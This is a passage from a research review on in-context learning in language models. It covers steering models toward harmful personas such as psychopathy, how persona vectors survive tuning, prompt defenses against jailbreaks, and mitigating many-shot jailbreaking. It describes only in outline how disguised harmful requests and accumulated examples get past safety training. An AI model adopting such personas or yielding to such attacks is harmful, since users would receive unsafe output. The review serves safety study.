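| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Before any examples, the same amount of steering makes hardly any visible difference. At 36 examples, it decides which way the model usually answers. The crossover point, where the log odds reach zero, is

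N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The discount makes a low prior more protective than it is in Arora and colleagues' formula. Without steering, lowering b from −6 to −12 quadruples N*, from 36 to 144. If the evidence were not discounted, N* would only double.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five sets of statements from the Anthropic collection that Choi and Li had used. The sets concerned psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The models saw 0 to 128 examples answered as the persona would answer them, then had to say whether they would make each statement. The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and persona, the researchers tested 25 different numbers of examples at 29 steering strengths and fitted the four constants to the average results.

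They then predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama, and 0.98 and 0.97 for the other two models. Predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. A 70-billion-parameter Llama also fitted well, at 0.98, but took on the personas after only a few examples. The predictions for unseen steering strengths are better evidence than the fit, because an S-shaped curve with four adjustable constants will fit many sets of data. If steering had changed the rate of learning instead of the starting point, a formula that adds the effects of steering and examples should have done worse.

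The fit has limits. Very strong steering pushed answers towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as phi-4-mini. The formula describes averages over 100 prompts better than single runs, and it allows only two possibilities, the trait and its absence. It was less accurate for traits that the models already tended to express, with a correlation of 0.87. A model that answers yes when asked whether it would make a callous statement also may not give more callous advice.

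Other evidence suggests that tuning leaves such directions in place. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour developed more slowly. Vectors from the base model still produced the traits in the fully tuned assistant, and a second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

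The team also tracked the effect of the vectors through each stage of tuning. Training on example answers weakened only the impolite vector's effect. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly during DPO, and the last stage of reinforcement learning reduced them little further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that tuning weakens a persona without removing it. This fits the prior-only account, but the network's response to an added vector doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same internal activity.

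### Safety instructions combined with demonstrations

If evidence adds up in log odds, an instruction to be safe and demonstrations of safe answers should work better together than either does alone. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that whether the combination worked better depended on the instruction and the model.

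One instruction told the model its role, a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and the other told it its task, to give helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both also told the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers added either three ordinary questions with answers or three refusals of harmful requests, then tested the models on harmful requests disguised to get past their training. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on one benchmark, AdvBench.

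| Model | Role alone | Role + ordinary answers | Role + refusals | Task alone | Task + ordinary answers | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

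Demonstrations raised the role instruction's score by up to 4.5 points and lowered the task instruction's by up to 21.2. In the four models without reasoning, demonstrations of refusals raised the role instruction's score by 2.2 points on average and lowered the task instruction's by 6.9. The reasoning model became less safe in every combination.

Wang and colleagues explain the gains in Bayesian terms. The role instruction makes a safe assistant probable, and the demonstrations add evidence for one. But refusals should also be evidence for a safe assistant after the task instruction. The researchers suggest that the losses occur because the extra text draws the network's attention away from the instruction. Their formula depends only on length, and the two instructions are about equally long, so it doesn't explain why the losses occurred with only one of them. They did not measure attention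 in the models.

The ordinary answers could have done harm for a Bayesian reason, since they show an assistant that answers whatever it is asked. But that would not explain why refusals lowered Qwen-7B's score by 13.6 points.

The contrast between roles and tasks is also less firm than the AdvBench figures suggest. Averaged over four benchmarks and all five models, ordinary answers lowered the role instruction's score by 0.6 points and refusals lowered it by 0.9. For the task instruction, the losses were 3.0 and 4.0 points. The standard deviations for these four averages were large, from 3.1 to 7.6 points. Each type of instruction also had only one wording, so some other difference between the two sentences may explain the contrast. Huang and colleagues had found that base Llama 2 models were safest with both rules and examples, but a developer can't assume that adding good examples to a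 good instruction will help a tuned model.

### Whether tuning changes the rate of updating

A tuned model could respond less to examples because it starts from a stronger prior or because it learns less from each example. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks where examples have to override the model's prior, such as predicting one person's opinions from that person's earlier answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, which also had examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So tuned models could still use examples to recognise a task, but were worse at using them to adapt to a person.

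Sorensen and colleagues also trained the base models with a different method, Spectrum Tuning. Each training text described a source, such as one survey respondent, and then listed many of its outputs in random order. The model learned to predict each output from the ones before it. The table shows how well the three versions of each model predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 answers by the same person in the prompt. The loss is log loss with natural logarithms, and lower is better.

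| Model | Base: accuracy, loss | Tuned: accuracy, loss | Spectrum-tuned: accuracy, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1%, 1.50 | 40.4%, 4.10 | 42.6%, 1.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1%, 1.74 | 40.6%, 4.35 | 44.3%, 1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6%, 1.57 | 39.4%, 1.76 | 41.7%, 1.42 |

Accuracy changed little, but the tuned Gemma and Qwen models gave far too much probability to their wrong answers. Gemma's loss of 4.10 means the tuned model typically gave the true answer a probability of under 2%, compared with 22% for the base model. Across new tasks, Spectrum Tuning roughly matched the base models' accuracy and sometimes improved on it.

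Sorensen and colleagues offer strong priors as one explanation. They also suggest that tuning concentrates too much on tasks with a single right answer, or on particular benchmarks. They average their scores over different numbers of examples, which makes it hard to tell a strong prior from slow updating. A tuned model with only a strong prior should catch up as examples accumulate, while one that updates slowly should fall further behind before it catches up.

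Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They found that targeted fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B reduced the effect of each further contrary example, whereas earlier work had changed only the starting point. The model still learned an unrelated task from examples as well as before. The ideal formula for preference training allows for this. If training rewards the usual behaviour more strongly as contrary examples accumulate, the shift in log odds is no longer constant, and the new term can cancel the evidence from the examples. Developers can therefore train the rate of updating, and can do so for one kind of behaviour at a time.

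Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's response to instructions. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model to favour each side of six such differences, then tested the copies on new dilemmas, including some about work and family, topics they had excluded from training.

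The copies soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all questions. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, though the original models had followed them well. A weaker penalty for departing from the original model made this worse. The copies kept following these instructions for longer in free-form answers, and some that no longer chose the other side's answer could still argue for it in their own words.

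An instruction could fail because the prior is so low that even strong evidence does not outweigh it. Dierking and colleagues therefore also asked the models which of the two answers expressed a described value, without asking them to adopt it. If training had changed only the prior, this ability should have survived. But it declined together with the ability to follow instructions, and the large majority of failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise the matching answer.

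The models may still have understood the values, however. The recognition test used the same two-option format as the training, so a model that had learned always to pick one kind of answer would fail it too. The later decline in free-form answers fits this explanation. So does the result of further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone, which restored much of the models' ability to follow instructions from either side and mostly preserved their new default. A developer could therefore give a model a default set of values and still train it to recognise and express others on request.
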